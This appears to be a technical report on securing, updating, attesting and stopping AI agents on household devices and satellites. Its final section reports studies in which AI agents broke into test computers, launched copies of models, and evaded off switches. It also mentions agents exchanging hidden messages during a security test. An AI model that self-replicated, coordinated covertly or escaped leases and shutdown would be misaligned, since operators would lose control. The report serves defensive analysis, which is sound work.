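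Ordinary code should do all this checking before the language model sees anything. The directing agent in the Imperial house stopped trusting its channel because it received forged and genuine messages together. If a filter had discarded the forgeries, as Anand and Pappas's filter discards extreme numbers, the agent would have seen only its operator's commands.

Signatures don't protect against hidden instructions, because a genuine agent that has been tricked will sign its harmful command correctly. Narrow permissions work better. The broker can allow the phone's agent to control lamps and forbid it to send anything to the lock. It can also tie each credential to one device, which would have stopped Azdoufal's token from opening other people's vacuums. The broker enforces these rules, so the small devices do no extra work, but the owner has to keep the rules up to date and will sometimes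 find that the agent can't do something useful. An agent that must unlock the door for guests can still unlock it for the wrong guest, unless the lock itself requires a code.

Restricting fallback to the cloud also makes the hub less useful. If the hub may never send camera images to the cloud, it has to give up when its own model fails. Such failures could be frequent, since Dahshan and colleagues' small local model answered none of the 20 hard questions. The owner could allow fallback for weather questions, forbid it for images, and have the hub announce each use. The home router should enforce the ban, because agent software can switch to the cloud by itself.

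| Risk | Defence | Cost on a small device | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sender | Authentication code or signature | 4 to 64 bytes per message, up to about 10 ms | Commands from a hijacked device under its own name |
| Repeated old command | Numbered messages | Some wear on flash memory | A new command that should not have been sent |
| Stolen device | Separate key in a protected chip | About a dollar per device | Whatever that one device was allowed to do |
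| Hidden instructions | Narrow permissions, fixed rules in the hardware | Almost none | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Silent use of the cloud | Fallback policy, enforced by the router | Harder tasks fail or wait | Data in the requests that the policy allows |
| Backdoor after quantization | Tests and repair of the quantized model | About 3 percent more memory | Triggers that the tests miss and the repair does not remove |
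| Many devices switching at once | Random delay in the fixed logic | Slower response | Devices whose fixed logic the attacker has replaced |

For a household, I'd be inclined to start with separate keys and narrow permissions, because they limit the damage from most of the other failures and don't need powerful hardware.

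## How can a fleet be updated, checked and switched off?

People keep finding flaws in devices long after they leave the factory. When the agents run on the devices themselves, the operator has to deliver each fix to every device, confirm that it arrived, and be able to stop a device that misbehaves.

### One update, from signature to rollback

Suppose an operator wants to replace the 2 GB model on 10,000 household hubs. The operator first calculates the new file's hash, a short number that changes if any bit of the file does. The hash goes into a manifest, a small document that also lists the version number and the hardware the model fits. The operator signs the manifest with a private key, preferably on a machine with no network connection, because anyone with this key can install software on the whole fleet.

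Each hub checks that the signature is valid and that the version number is higher than its own. Without the version check, an attacker could send an old, validly signed model with a known flaw. The hub then downloads the file, recalculates the hash and compares it with the expected one. It stores the new model beside the old one, which takes 4 GB instead of 2, so that a power cut during the download does no harm.

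Next the hub tests the new model on prompts with known answers. At the speed and energy use that Liao and colleagues measured on a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator, 200 answers would take 22 minutes and 8,000 joules. If the model fails the test, or the hub doesn't confirm success within a set time, the hub rolls back to the old model. Once the hub has accepted the new version, the rule about version numbers also blocks a legitimate return to the old one, so the operator has to sign the old model again under a higher number.

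A staged release starts with a few devices. If 100 of the 10,000 hubs get the update first, a fault that affects one hub in 50 has an 87 percent chance of appearing on at least one of them. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 10 percent. In a second stage of 1,000 hubs, it would be 63 percent, so the stages should grow gradually.

### Getting a model to a satellite

A 2 GB model takes about 4.4 hours to upload at 1 Mbit/s. With 32 minutes of contact a day, the upload would take more than eight days, and the uplink could carry nothing else during that time.

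Satellite uplinks vary widely in capacity. *Resource-Aware Parameter-Efficient Model Adaptation for Onboard High-Dimensional Data* (2026) reports an average uplink speed of about 12 Mbit/s on a working satellite, compared with nearly 100 Mbit/s for the downlink. *SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts typical uplinks at tens to a few hundred kilobits per second, with four to six contacts of about ten minutes a day. SpIRIT, a small Australian satellite, could receive only about 100 kilobytes a day.

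| Uplink | 2 GB model | 500-character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SpIRIT, 100 KB a day | 55 years | 0.5% of a day's allowance |
| 200 kbit/s, 50 minutes a day | 27 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s, 32 minutes a day | 8.3 days | 0.004 seconds |
| 12 Mbit/s, 32 minutes a day | 22 minutes | 0.0003 seconds |

SateLight, a system Wen and colleagues built, sends only the differences between the old and new versions of a program, and the satellite uses them to rebuild the new version. For one object-detection program with about a tenth of its code changed, the full package was 943 MB and would have taken nearly 11 hours to send at 200 kbit/s. The differences came to 49 KB and took two seconds. Sending just the changed files would have taken six seconds, so most of the saving comes from not resending everything. On average, SateLight took 57 percent less time than sending the changed files, and it rebuilt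 every program correctly.

Wen and colleagues made these measurements on a Raspberry Pi on the ground, using artificial edits such as extra comments and unused variables. They also tried the system on BUPT-2, a satellite in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the percentages to the satellite, but the original paper reports them for the Pi.

Sending only the differences helps much less with a model, because retraining usually changes most of its weights a little. An adapter is often a better choice, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Its correction can be the product of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, an adapter for a four-billion-parameter model takes up about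 31 MB at 16 bits and uploads in about four minutes at 1 Mbit/s, within a single eight-minute pass.

SateLight also rolls back updates without help from the ground. When a program stops with an error code, SateLight restores the last stable version. This catches crashes, but a model that has started to mistake mist for smoke keeps running normally and returns no error code. Only a test with known answers would detect that error.

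### Retraining a model in orbit with ten labels

SpIRIT's operators avoided sending a model by having the satellite retrain part of its own cloud detector, as Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues describe in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*. The detector, a small neural network with about 2.5 million parameters, had been trained on images from a different satellite. On 128 pictures that SpIRIT took in orbit, it was right only 42 percent of the time.

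A full picture took up 6 to 7 MB and SpIRIT could send down about 1 MB a day, so downloading pictures to label them and retrain the network on the ground would have taken about a week per picture. The satellite instead sent the network's raw scores, with the time and place of each picture. Software on the ground looked up the cloud cover for a grid of 36 points around each place. If the points broadly agreed, it labelled the picture as cloudy or clear without anyone seeing it. If they didn't, the satellite sent a thumbnail and a person chose the label. This was needed for 27 of the 128 pictures.

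The team then picked the ten pictures for which the network's results differed most from the weather records. The network had classified them all as cloudy, but they were all labelled clear. The operators sent up only these labels, and SpIRIT retrained the last layer of the network on the stored pictures.

On 20 other pictures, the original network got 2 right and the retrained one got 19. But 17 of the 20 were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would have got 17. Adjusting the original network's threshold between clear and cloudy, without retraining, had already raised its score to 8. The answers used to score 16 of the pictures came from weather records, not from anyone looking at the pictures. Oddly, training on ten clear pictures made the network much better at recognising cloudy ones. Joukhadar and colleagues had planned to test 98 more pictures, but the spacecraft developed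 faults and the mission ended. The flight shows that a satellite can retrain a model from a few bytes of instructions, but it is weak evidence that the new model was good.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A prompt is far smaller than an adapter, and operators gave NAVI-Orbital new tasks by changing its prompt. Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, tested how far prompts alone can extend what an unchanged model does. They gave SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a text describes, 129 pictures of satellites and asked it to find four kinds of part. An outline counted as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least half of the total area the two covered. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed parts and false finds.

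| Part | Score |
|---|---|
| Spacecraft body | 0.64 |
| Solar array | 0.60 |
| Antenna | 0.22 |
| Thruster | 0.08 |

Prompts alone were therefore fairly useful for large parts and nearly useless for thrusters. The wording mattered a great deal. On a separate set of pictures, a fuller description of the spacecraft body, including "boxy or cylindrical", raised its score from 0.27 to 0.49. Welsh and colleagues found good wording by comparing prompts on 1,433 labelled pictures. An operator who wants the satellite to find something new may have no such pictures, so the prompt would be quick to send but hard to test. They ran the model on a powerful workstation, so its speed and energy use on a satellite's computer remain unknown.

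### Old and new versions side by side

During a staged release, part of the fleet runs the old version and part runs the new one. Suppose an operator sends a 2 GB model to one of four satellites, which takes eight days. The operator watches that satellite for a week, then sends the model to the other three. The whole release takes about 23 days, and the satellites run different versions for 15 of them. Sending the file to all four at the start, but activating it on only one, cuts this mixed period to the week of watching.

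Running different model versions in one fleet can break coordination even if each version works well alone. If the old model scores targets from 0 to 10 and the new one from 0 to 100, the updated satellite will win nearly every auction. With Starling's method, two versions that rank signals differently would disagree constantly.

The usual precautions come from ordinary networked software. Each message carries a version number, new versions can still read messages from old ones, and the fleet keeps using the old rules for bids and plans until every member confirms the update. But a hub in a holiday home may be off for six months, so the operator also needs to set a date after which the others switch to the new rules without it. Running two versions in one fleet has a small advantage, because they probably share fewer errors than two identical copies.

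### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new rules for detecting attacks to the Windows machines it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file made Windows crash, and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

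CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 values listed in the definition of one kind of rule and the 20 values that the program on each computer supplied. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. When one of the new rules required a specific value there, the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the rule because it was also written for 21 values.

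CrowdStrike already released new program code in stages, starting with its own machines, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules went to everyone at once because they had to keep up with new attacks. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and stressed in its review that such a file is "not code". Fleet operators should release new prompts in stages, though they will be tempted not to, because a prompt isn't code either and uploads in a fraction of a second.

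Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected. Those that crashed often could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. Technicians can't reach a satellite, so it has to be able to restore its old software on its own.

CrowdStrike has since added test releases to small groups, wider stages with a waiting period after each, and more control for customers. Waiting has a cost as well, because attackers can use a known flaw until the fix arrives. Let *a* be the share of unpatched devices that attackers take over each day, *d* the average delay in days that staging adds, and *b* the chance that an untested update disables the fleet. If losing a device is equally bad either way, and the first stage catches a bad update, staging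 is better when

*a* × *d* < *b*

If attackers take over 0.1 percent of devices a day and staging adds three days, the fleet loses 0.3 percent, which is better than a 1 percent chance of losing everything. If they take over 2 percent a day, the fleet loses 6 percent during the same delay, and the operator should hurry. The operator can still keep a short first stage. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed machines so quickly that an hour on a few thousand of them would very likely have revealed the problem.

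### What attestation proves

After an update, the operator needs to know what software each device is running. A hijacked hub can falsely report that it has the latest version. Attestation replaces that report with a cryptographic proof, which usually relies on a protected chip or a protected part of the processor.

When the device starts, a small program that nobody can alter calculates the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the agent software and the model file. The chip combines these measurements in a register:

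new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts later can't remove the trace of its own loading. To check the device, the operator sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents a hijacked device from replaying an old answer. The operator then compares the register's value with the one that the approved software should produce.

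A match shows that the device loaded the approved software, but not that the model behaves well. If an operator approves a model with a hidden backdoor, like those Egashira and colleagues made, every device with it will still pass the check. Attackers who take over a running program through a flaw in its memory handling also leave the startup measurements unchanged.

The result also covers only what the device measures. The prompt and the agent's stored memories can change its behaviour as much as a new model would, and they often change daily. The phone in the Imperial house could have passed a check of its software and local model while a cloud model gave the answers. SpIRIT's operators had no approved hash for its retrained network, because the weights existed nowhere on the ground. They could have checked the training program and the ten labels, but not the retrained weights.

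### When radiation changes the weights

A model can also change without an update. In orbit, charged particles occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The harm depends on which bit flips. A weight of 0.10 stored in 16 bits becomes about 6,554 if the top bit of its exponent flips. Stored in 4 bits, as in the earlier example, the same weight can only take one of sixteen values, and a single flip moves it by at most 0.40.

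Some danger remains after quantization because each group's step and minimum are stored at 16 bits. If the top exponent bit flips in a step of 0.05, the step grows to about 3,277 and nearly the whole group becomes useless. In this format, two bits out of every 288 are that sensitive.

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan flipped bits in an image classifier whose 8-bit weights total 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, but flipping 13 carefully chosen bits lowered it from 69.8 to 0.1 percent. Models stored at full precision, with 32 bits per parameter, are more fragile. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the parameters in large image classifiers contain a bit whose flip alone reduces accuracy by more than 10 percent of its original value. If each of those parameters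 has one such bit, about one random flip in 70 would do that much damage.

Radiation flips bits at random, so the result for 100 random flips is the better guide for a quantized model on a satellite. But both studies flipped bits in software and used image classifiers, not language models in orbit. A small change may also harm a language model more when it runs for many steps, as quantization does.

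Error-correcting memory is the standard defence. It typically adds 8 bits to every 64, enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two. A 2 GB model therefore needs an extra 256 MB. Cheap boards often lack this memory, so software can instead store a hash for each megabyte of the model and regularly check the model against them. The 2,000 or so hashes take up 64 KB. If one doesn't match, the satellite reloads that megabyte from storage, and if the stored copy is damaged too, a ground station can resend it in eight seconds at 1 Mbit/s. OrbitWeaver's saved data would need a similar check. The hashes can't protect the key-value cache while a model is adding to it, so a flipped bit there may still spoil an answer.

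### Permission that expires

A stop command reaches only devices that are in contact, and a device that has gone wrong may no longer receive messages. An operator can instead give each device a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless renewed, and can then stop even an unreachable device by not renewing its lease.

Suppose a satellite can go up to 12 hours without contact. With a 6-hour lease on its permission to act, even a healthy satellite stops halfway through a 12-hour gap. With a 24-hour lease, it keeps working, but it can act for up to a day after its last renewal even if the operator has revoked its permission. The operator can still send a stop command at the next contact, within 12 hours, so the lease matters most when that command fails to get through.

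Missed contacts make the choice harder. Suppose a contact is scheduled every 12 hours and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing.

| Lease | Contacts missed in a row before a healthy device stops | Such stops per year | Longest that a revoked device can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 | about 730 | 6 hours |
| Just over 12 hours | 1 | about 35 | 12 hours |
| Just over 24 hours | 2 | about 2 | 24 hours |
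| Just over 36 hours | 3 | about 0.1 | 36 hours |

A device can hold separate leases for different functions. A satellite might have a one-week lease for taking pictures and a six-hour lease for firing its thrusters. A household lock could have a long lease for checking codes at the door and a short one for accepting new guests.

The fixed logic below the agent has to enforce the lease, since a faulty agent could ignore it. That logic needs a clock that the agent can't reset. A device without a battery-backed clock can't measure how long it was off, so it should treat its lease as expired after any loss of power. Huang and colleagues describe satellite computers that restart as often as once a minute. On those computers, this rule would stop the agent almost permanently, so the clock would have to be in another part of the spacecraft.

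Leases also let an attacker shut down the whole fleet by jamming the radio link or disabling the renewal server until the leases expire. The same can happen if the company that renews them goes bankrupt or ends the service. In 2016, the Google sister company Nest shut down the service behind Revolv, a $300 home hub, and the hubs stopped working. The owner of a household device should therefore be able to renew its lease locally, and expiry should remove only the agent's control, not the basic functions of the house.

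### What counts as stopped

Stopping a device that controls something physical requires shutting down the agent while simpler software keeps the device in a safe state. Turning off the power is rarely the safest way to do it.

| Device | Danger of switching everything off | Safer stop |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Loses sunlight, heat and contact with the ground | Stop the agent, point the panels at the Sun and keep the radio listening |
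| Front-door lock | Stays open, or shuts people in | Keep the door shut from outside, let people out, and accept a physical key |
| Heater | Pipes freeze in winter | Go back to a plain thermostat at a low temperature |

Satellites already have a fallback of this kind, called safe mode, but it can sometimes cause harm. In Starling's test with Starlink, one satellite accepted responsibility for moving out of the way. If its lease had expired just afterwards, both satellites would have stayed on course. The fixed logic should therefore finish any manoeuvre that other devices depend on, or notify them that it won't.

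A lock that has begun to move should finish closing unless something is in the way. How a heater should stop depends on the weather and on who lives in the house. A large fleet must not stop all at once, because demand for electricity would drop suddenly. Giving each device a random delay spreads out the drop, as well as the rise when devices switch on, but an overheating heater has to skip the delay.

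### Who has to do this by law

The most detailed duties fall on manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with a network connection, including household hubs and locks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, while the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller report. These duties cover products already on sale.

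The official text on EUR-Lex also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do. These reporting rules set no deadline for the fix. The Act's main obligations begin on 11 December 2027. They include Annex I, which, in the copy at Springlex (2024), requires that security updates can fix a product's flaws and, where applicable, install automatically by default. Under Article 13, manufacturers must support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that the main obligations will cover a product sold before that date only if someone substantially modifies the product. Many hubs now in people's homes will therefore never fall under the duty to provide updates.

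The United Kingdom's product security rules require less but took effect earlier. Since 29 April 2024, they have banned default passwords that are shared or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The rules set no minimum period, so a manufacturer can comply by stating a very short one.

The EU AI Act requires only systems that it classes as high-risk to be designed so that a person can halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. An agent that dims the lights is very unlikely to count as high-risk. An agent that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity or heating could, and the duty applies to such systems from 2 December 2027.

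The oldest and broadest rule for satellites is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which the state concerned must authorise and continuously supervise. The treaty doesn't define continuing supervision or mention autonomous machines, so the details depend on national licences.

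| Duty | Who must act | Does it assume a reachable device? |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws (EU) | Manufacturer | No, although the manufacturer may learn of them late |
| Provide security updates (EU, from December 2027) | Manufacturer | Yes, for the update to take effect |
| State the support period (UK) | Manufacturer | No |
| Allow a person to stop a high-risk system (EU, from December 2027) | Provider builds it in; the organisation using the system assigns people to oversee it | Yes, unless the device can also stop itself |
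| Supervise activities in space (Outer Space Treaty) | State | At least some of the time |

A manufacturer can publish an update within hours of finding a flaw, but a hub that stays unplugged until spring will still have the flaw when it comes back on. None of these rules requires a lease, although a state could make one a condition of a satellite licence.

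## Could a large AI system spread itself over many small devices?

An AI system that had copied itself onto other people's devices would not depend on a lease that could expire. Some people therefore worry about a powerful AI system that runs on millions of household devices and has no off switch. For that to happen, an AI system would have to spread without permission. In addition, either a large model would have to be able to run in pieces on small devices, or many small models would have to be able to match a large one.

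### A trillion parameters in pieces

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It could be stored across 500 devices with 1 GB free each, or about a million microcontrollers with 512 KB each.

Running it at a useful speed is much harder. A model's layers work in order, so each device has to wait for the one before it. If every hop takes 20 ms, one token takes

500 × 0.02 s = 10 s

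and an answer of 100 tokens takes 17 minutes. On a million microcontrollers, a single token would take five and a half hours.

A delay of 20 ms per token is realistic for good hardware. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a test of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits. One PC produced 24.54 tokens a second, while two PCs that each held part of the model produced 16.33. The second PC added 20 ms per token, about 6 ms from the Wi-Fi network and 14 ms from software. Splitting a model that fits on one computer can therefore make it slower.

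Each device also has to read its weights. At 10 GB per second, reading 1 GB takes a tenth of a second, so 500 devices reading in turn take another 50 seconds, which brings the total to a minute per token.

A mixture-of-experts model would be much faster. Suppose it has 60 layers and uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. It then reads 16 GB per token instead of 500 GB, which takes 1.6 seconds. Each layer needs about two hops, one to the devices with the chosen experts and one back, so 120 hops add 2.4 seconds, for a total of about four seconds per token. The fleet still has to store all 500 GB because the next token may use different experts.

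Long prompts also use a lot of bandwidth. In their work on the 2024 system *JARVIS*, Sirera Perelló, Groen and colleagues calculate that a device running part of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model passes on about 16 KB per token, or 125 MB for an 8,000-token prompt. Each such transfer would take 50 seconds on a home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s.

### Why more requests don't shorten the wait

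While a token passes through 500 devices, 499 are idle at any moment. If 500 people send requests at once, each device can work on a different request. Counting only the 20 ms hops, the fleet then produces 50 tokens a second in total, but each person still waits ten seconds per token.

Serving all the requests also takes more memory, because every device has to keep its part of the key-value cache for each one. If the full cache for one request takes up 1 GiB, 500 requests need another 1 GiB on every device, roughly as much as the weights.

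In the test with two PCs, handling two requests at once raised the total to about 29 tokens a second, or fewer than 15 for each request. *FlowSpec* (2025) points out that edge devices often have too few requests for this to help. It uses speculative decoding instead, which can speed up a single answer. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If each guess is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model makes *k* guesses, one pass produces on average

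(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

tokens. Three guesses at 70 percent give about 2.5 tokens, so a ten-second pass yields a token every four seconds. With both techniques, the two PCs reached 44 tokens a second across two requests. Each request still got slightly fewer than the single PC had produced without either technique.

### Tests on real devices

Petals ran its 176-billion-parameter model on graphics cards, but recent tests on smaller hardware use much smaller models. *LEDGE* (2026) compares a simulator with measurements from ten Jetson and Raspberry Pi boards running models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. *HALO* (2026), designed for networks that lose messages, uses models with 8 and 13 billion parameters.

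*Voltron* (2026) shows that dividing a model evenly among different phones can fail because the phone with the least memory runs out. An 8 GB model split evenly over four phones needs 2 GB on each, so if one phone has only 1 GB free, the group can't run the model, however much memory the others have.

The test closest to the household scenario used Android television boxes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the research, which was done at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers bought 15 boxes for $55 each and divided a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters among them, two layers per box. The report says the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second on one local network.

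That is about 2.6 seconds per token, or 170 ms per box, more than eight times the delay assumed above. A chain of 500 such boxes would take about 85 seconds per token. Many separate groups of 15 would be more practical. For wireless networks, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* similarly recommends splitting each model only among devices with fast local links and putting copies of it in different places.

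### When devices drop out

A model split across a chain of devices stops working if any part is missing. If each of 500 devices is available 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 500 are available at once only 0.7 percent of the time. With two copies of every part, on 1,000 devices, the full model is available 95 percent of the time. Devices that are available only 90 percent of the time need four copies of every part, or 2,000 devices, to reach the same level. A neighbourhood power cut could remove all the copies of a part at once.

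The replacement also has to rebuild the lost device's cache before the answer can continue, so the other devices need to keep or recompute the data they sent earlier.

Another option is to skip the missing layer. Sirera Perelló and colleagues ran an 18-layer Gemma model on 18 radio nodes in a network emulator and asked it what to do in Barcelona. Without layer 2, it still gave a relevant answer. Without layers 1 and 8, it wrote fluently about "the best city in Barcelona". It produced gibberish without layers 11 and 18. Removing one layer usually did little harm to its multiple-choice score, although the first layer and some middle ones were critical.

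However, multiple-choice questions are an easy test for an agent. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the sixteen layers from a small Llama model, its function calling fell to zero until they retrained it. A fleet that skips layers could lose the ability to use tools while still producing readable text.

### Can many small models match a large one?

Separate small models avoid most of these delays because each fits on its own device or small group of devices. Whether they can replace a large model depends on the task.

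Teams of small models do well at jobs that are mostly looking things up and using tools. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, divided the work among a few specialists. On tool-heavy tests of research, science and mathematics, these teams could beat much larger single models with the same tools. The orchestrator's ability mattered more than the specialists' ability. A household would therefore do best to put its strongest model on the hub that directs the other devices, but the team would then depend on that hub.

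Results are less favourable when small models reason together without such a division of work. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), teams of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored below the 64.3 percent that the 70-billion-parameter version reached alone, even when the teams used more computing power. According to the paper, earlier work had found small models ahead in some comparisons, so the result may depend on the models and how they were quantized.

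A team can also get stuck on a problem that none of its members can solve. *AgentCollab* (2026) describes small agents that answer each step quickly but need more steps, and that follow unproductive lines of reasoning on hard problems. When one small agent could hand over to a large model after it stopped making progress, its score on difficult maths questions rose from 8.0 to 21.1 percent. This is a form of cloud fallback, so it doesn't help a fleet that has no large model to call.

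Small models have their best chance when software can score the answers. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ways to use the same number of agents. Separate agents give many attempts to choose from, while a team shares ideas and usually produces a better attempt. Several small teams get much of both advantages. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with these invented averages and spreads:

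| How 100 agents work | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75 |
| In ten teams of ten | 65 | 8 | 10 | 77 |
| In one team of 100 | 68 | 8 | 1 | 68 |

In the experiments, ten teams of ten agents beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. At equal dollar cost, teams of a 27-billion-parameter model also beat the larger GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. But even at 4.5 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 15 GB, which is too much for most household hubs.

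The method also needs a reliable score to pick the best attempt. A simulator can score a satellite's observation plan, but nothing on board can confirm whether a picture shows smoke or mist. Without a score, the agents have to vote, and each extra copy helps less when the copies make the same errors.

### Copying without permission

An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another computer and starts the copy without human help. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Success rates in its controlled tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2025. The institute judged success in the real world unlikely at that time.

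These tests measure separate tasks. UK AISI explains that a model that fails some of them probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all may still fail to combine them. A model with an independent 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The institute also simulated payment and cloud services, so the identity checks that models struggled with in its first published round may have been easier or harder than real ones.

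Other groups have tested the whole sequence. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a Fudan University study of thirty models from eight families, reported success. In May 2026, the research group Palisade reported that agents had broken into computers in a test network and launched working copies there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. Agents based on Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they installed an open Qwen model instead. The target computers had weak defences, and Palisade told the agents which ones to attack.

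Palisade also simulated an unlimited supply of such targets. One system produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, since real attackers would have to find poorly defended computers with powerful graphics chips.

Zhou and Freeman looked at much weaker hardware. A nine-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of device. When it passed notes to the next generation, its success rate at this step rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

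GLM-5.2, a larger open model, completed the whole sequence. It took over all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the devices were emulated and left open to anyone who connected, and GLM-5.2 installed an eight-billion-parameter model rather than a copy of itself. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments did not show self-replication. The objection is fair for this test, because a fleet that needs GLM-5.2 to direct it still depends on a large computer that someone can switch off.

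Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents exchanged hidden messages during a security test and then acted together in July 2026. Those agents also ran on data-centre models.

### Will better small models remove the hardware limit?

Zhou and Freeman expect that if models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. Models that carry their own weights from device to device could follow soon after. The forecast is plausible because small models have also improved quickly on other agent tasks, but it extrapolates a trend from simplified tests.

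Even then, few household devices could hold such a model alone. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 17 GB and a nine-billion-parameter one about 5 GB, while the television boxes had at most 4 GB of memory. The model would have to run across a group of boxes, which would mean delays and missing parts, or be shrunk further without losing the necessary skills.

Bandwidth is a serious obstacle for large models. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly says that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports similar doubts from other specialists. This objection is weaker for a 5 GB model, which a 20 Mbit/s connection can upload in about half an hour,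 and weaker still in homes, where nobody monitors the traffic.

Slow hardware gives defenders more time. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller controlling model took 28 to 51 hours to prepare a device to run the model, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow by 26 percent a day, and removing about 21 percent of the copies each day would hold the number steady. Without removals, one copy would become 133,000 in about seven weeks.

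Zhou and Freeman used that number to estimate the output of a botnet of two million television boxes, with 15 boxes running each copy of the model. They put its total computing power at no more than about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. 华尔街见闻 gives a total of 80,000 tokens a second, but the measured rate of 0.39 tokens a second per group of 15 would give about 52,000, so the estimate presumably assumes a more efficient set-up. Either way, the fleet would be running about 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model rather than one much larger model.

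It would also waste a lot of power. If each box draws 5 watts, two million draw 10 MW, while 40 H100 chips draw about 28 kW. That would rule out the design for most legitimate operators, but an intruder doesn't pay for the electricity, and an owner is unlikely to notice 5 watts. Heat may be easier to notice, since the Raspberry Pi that Liao and colleagues tested slowed down after 15 minutes of continuous work.

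Some agents could spread without copying a model. *personality self replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, whose instructions and memories are a few text files and whose reasoning comes from models hosted elsewhere. These files fit on almost any device and take little bandwidth to copy. But each copy needs access to a hosted model, and the provider can close the account. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses.
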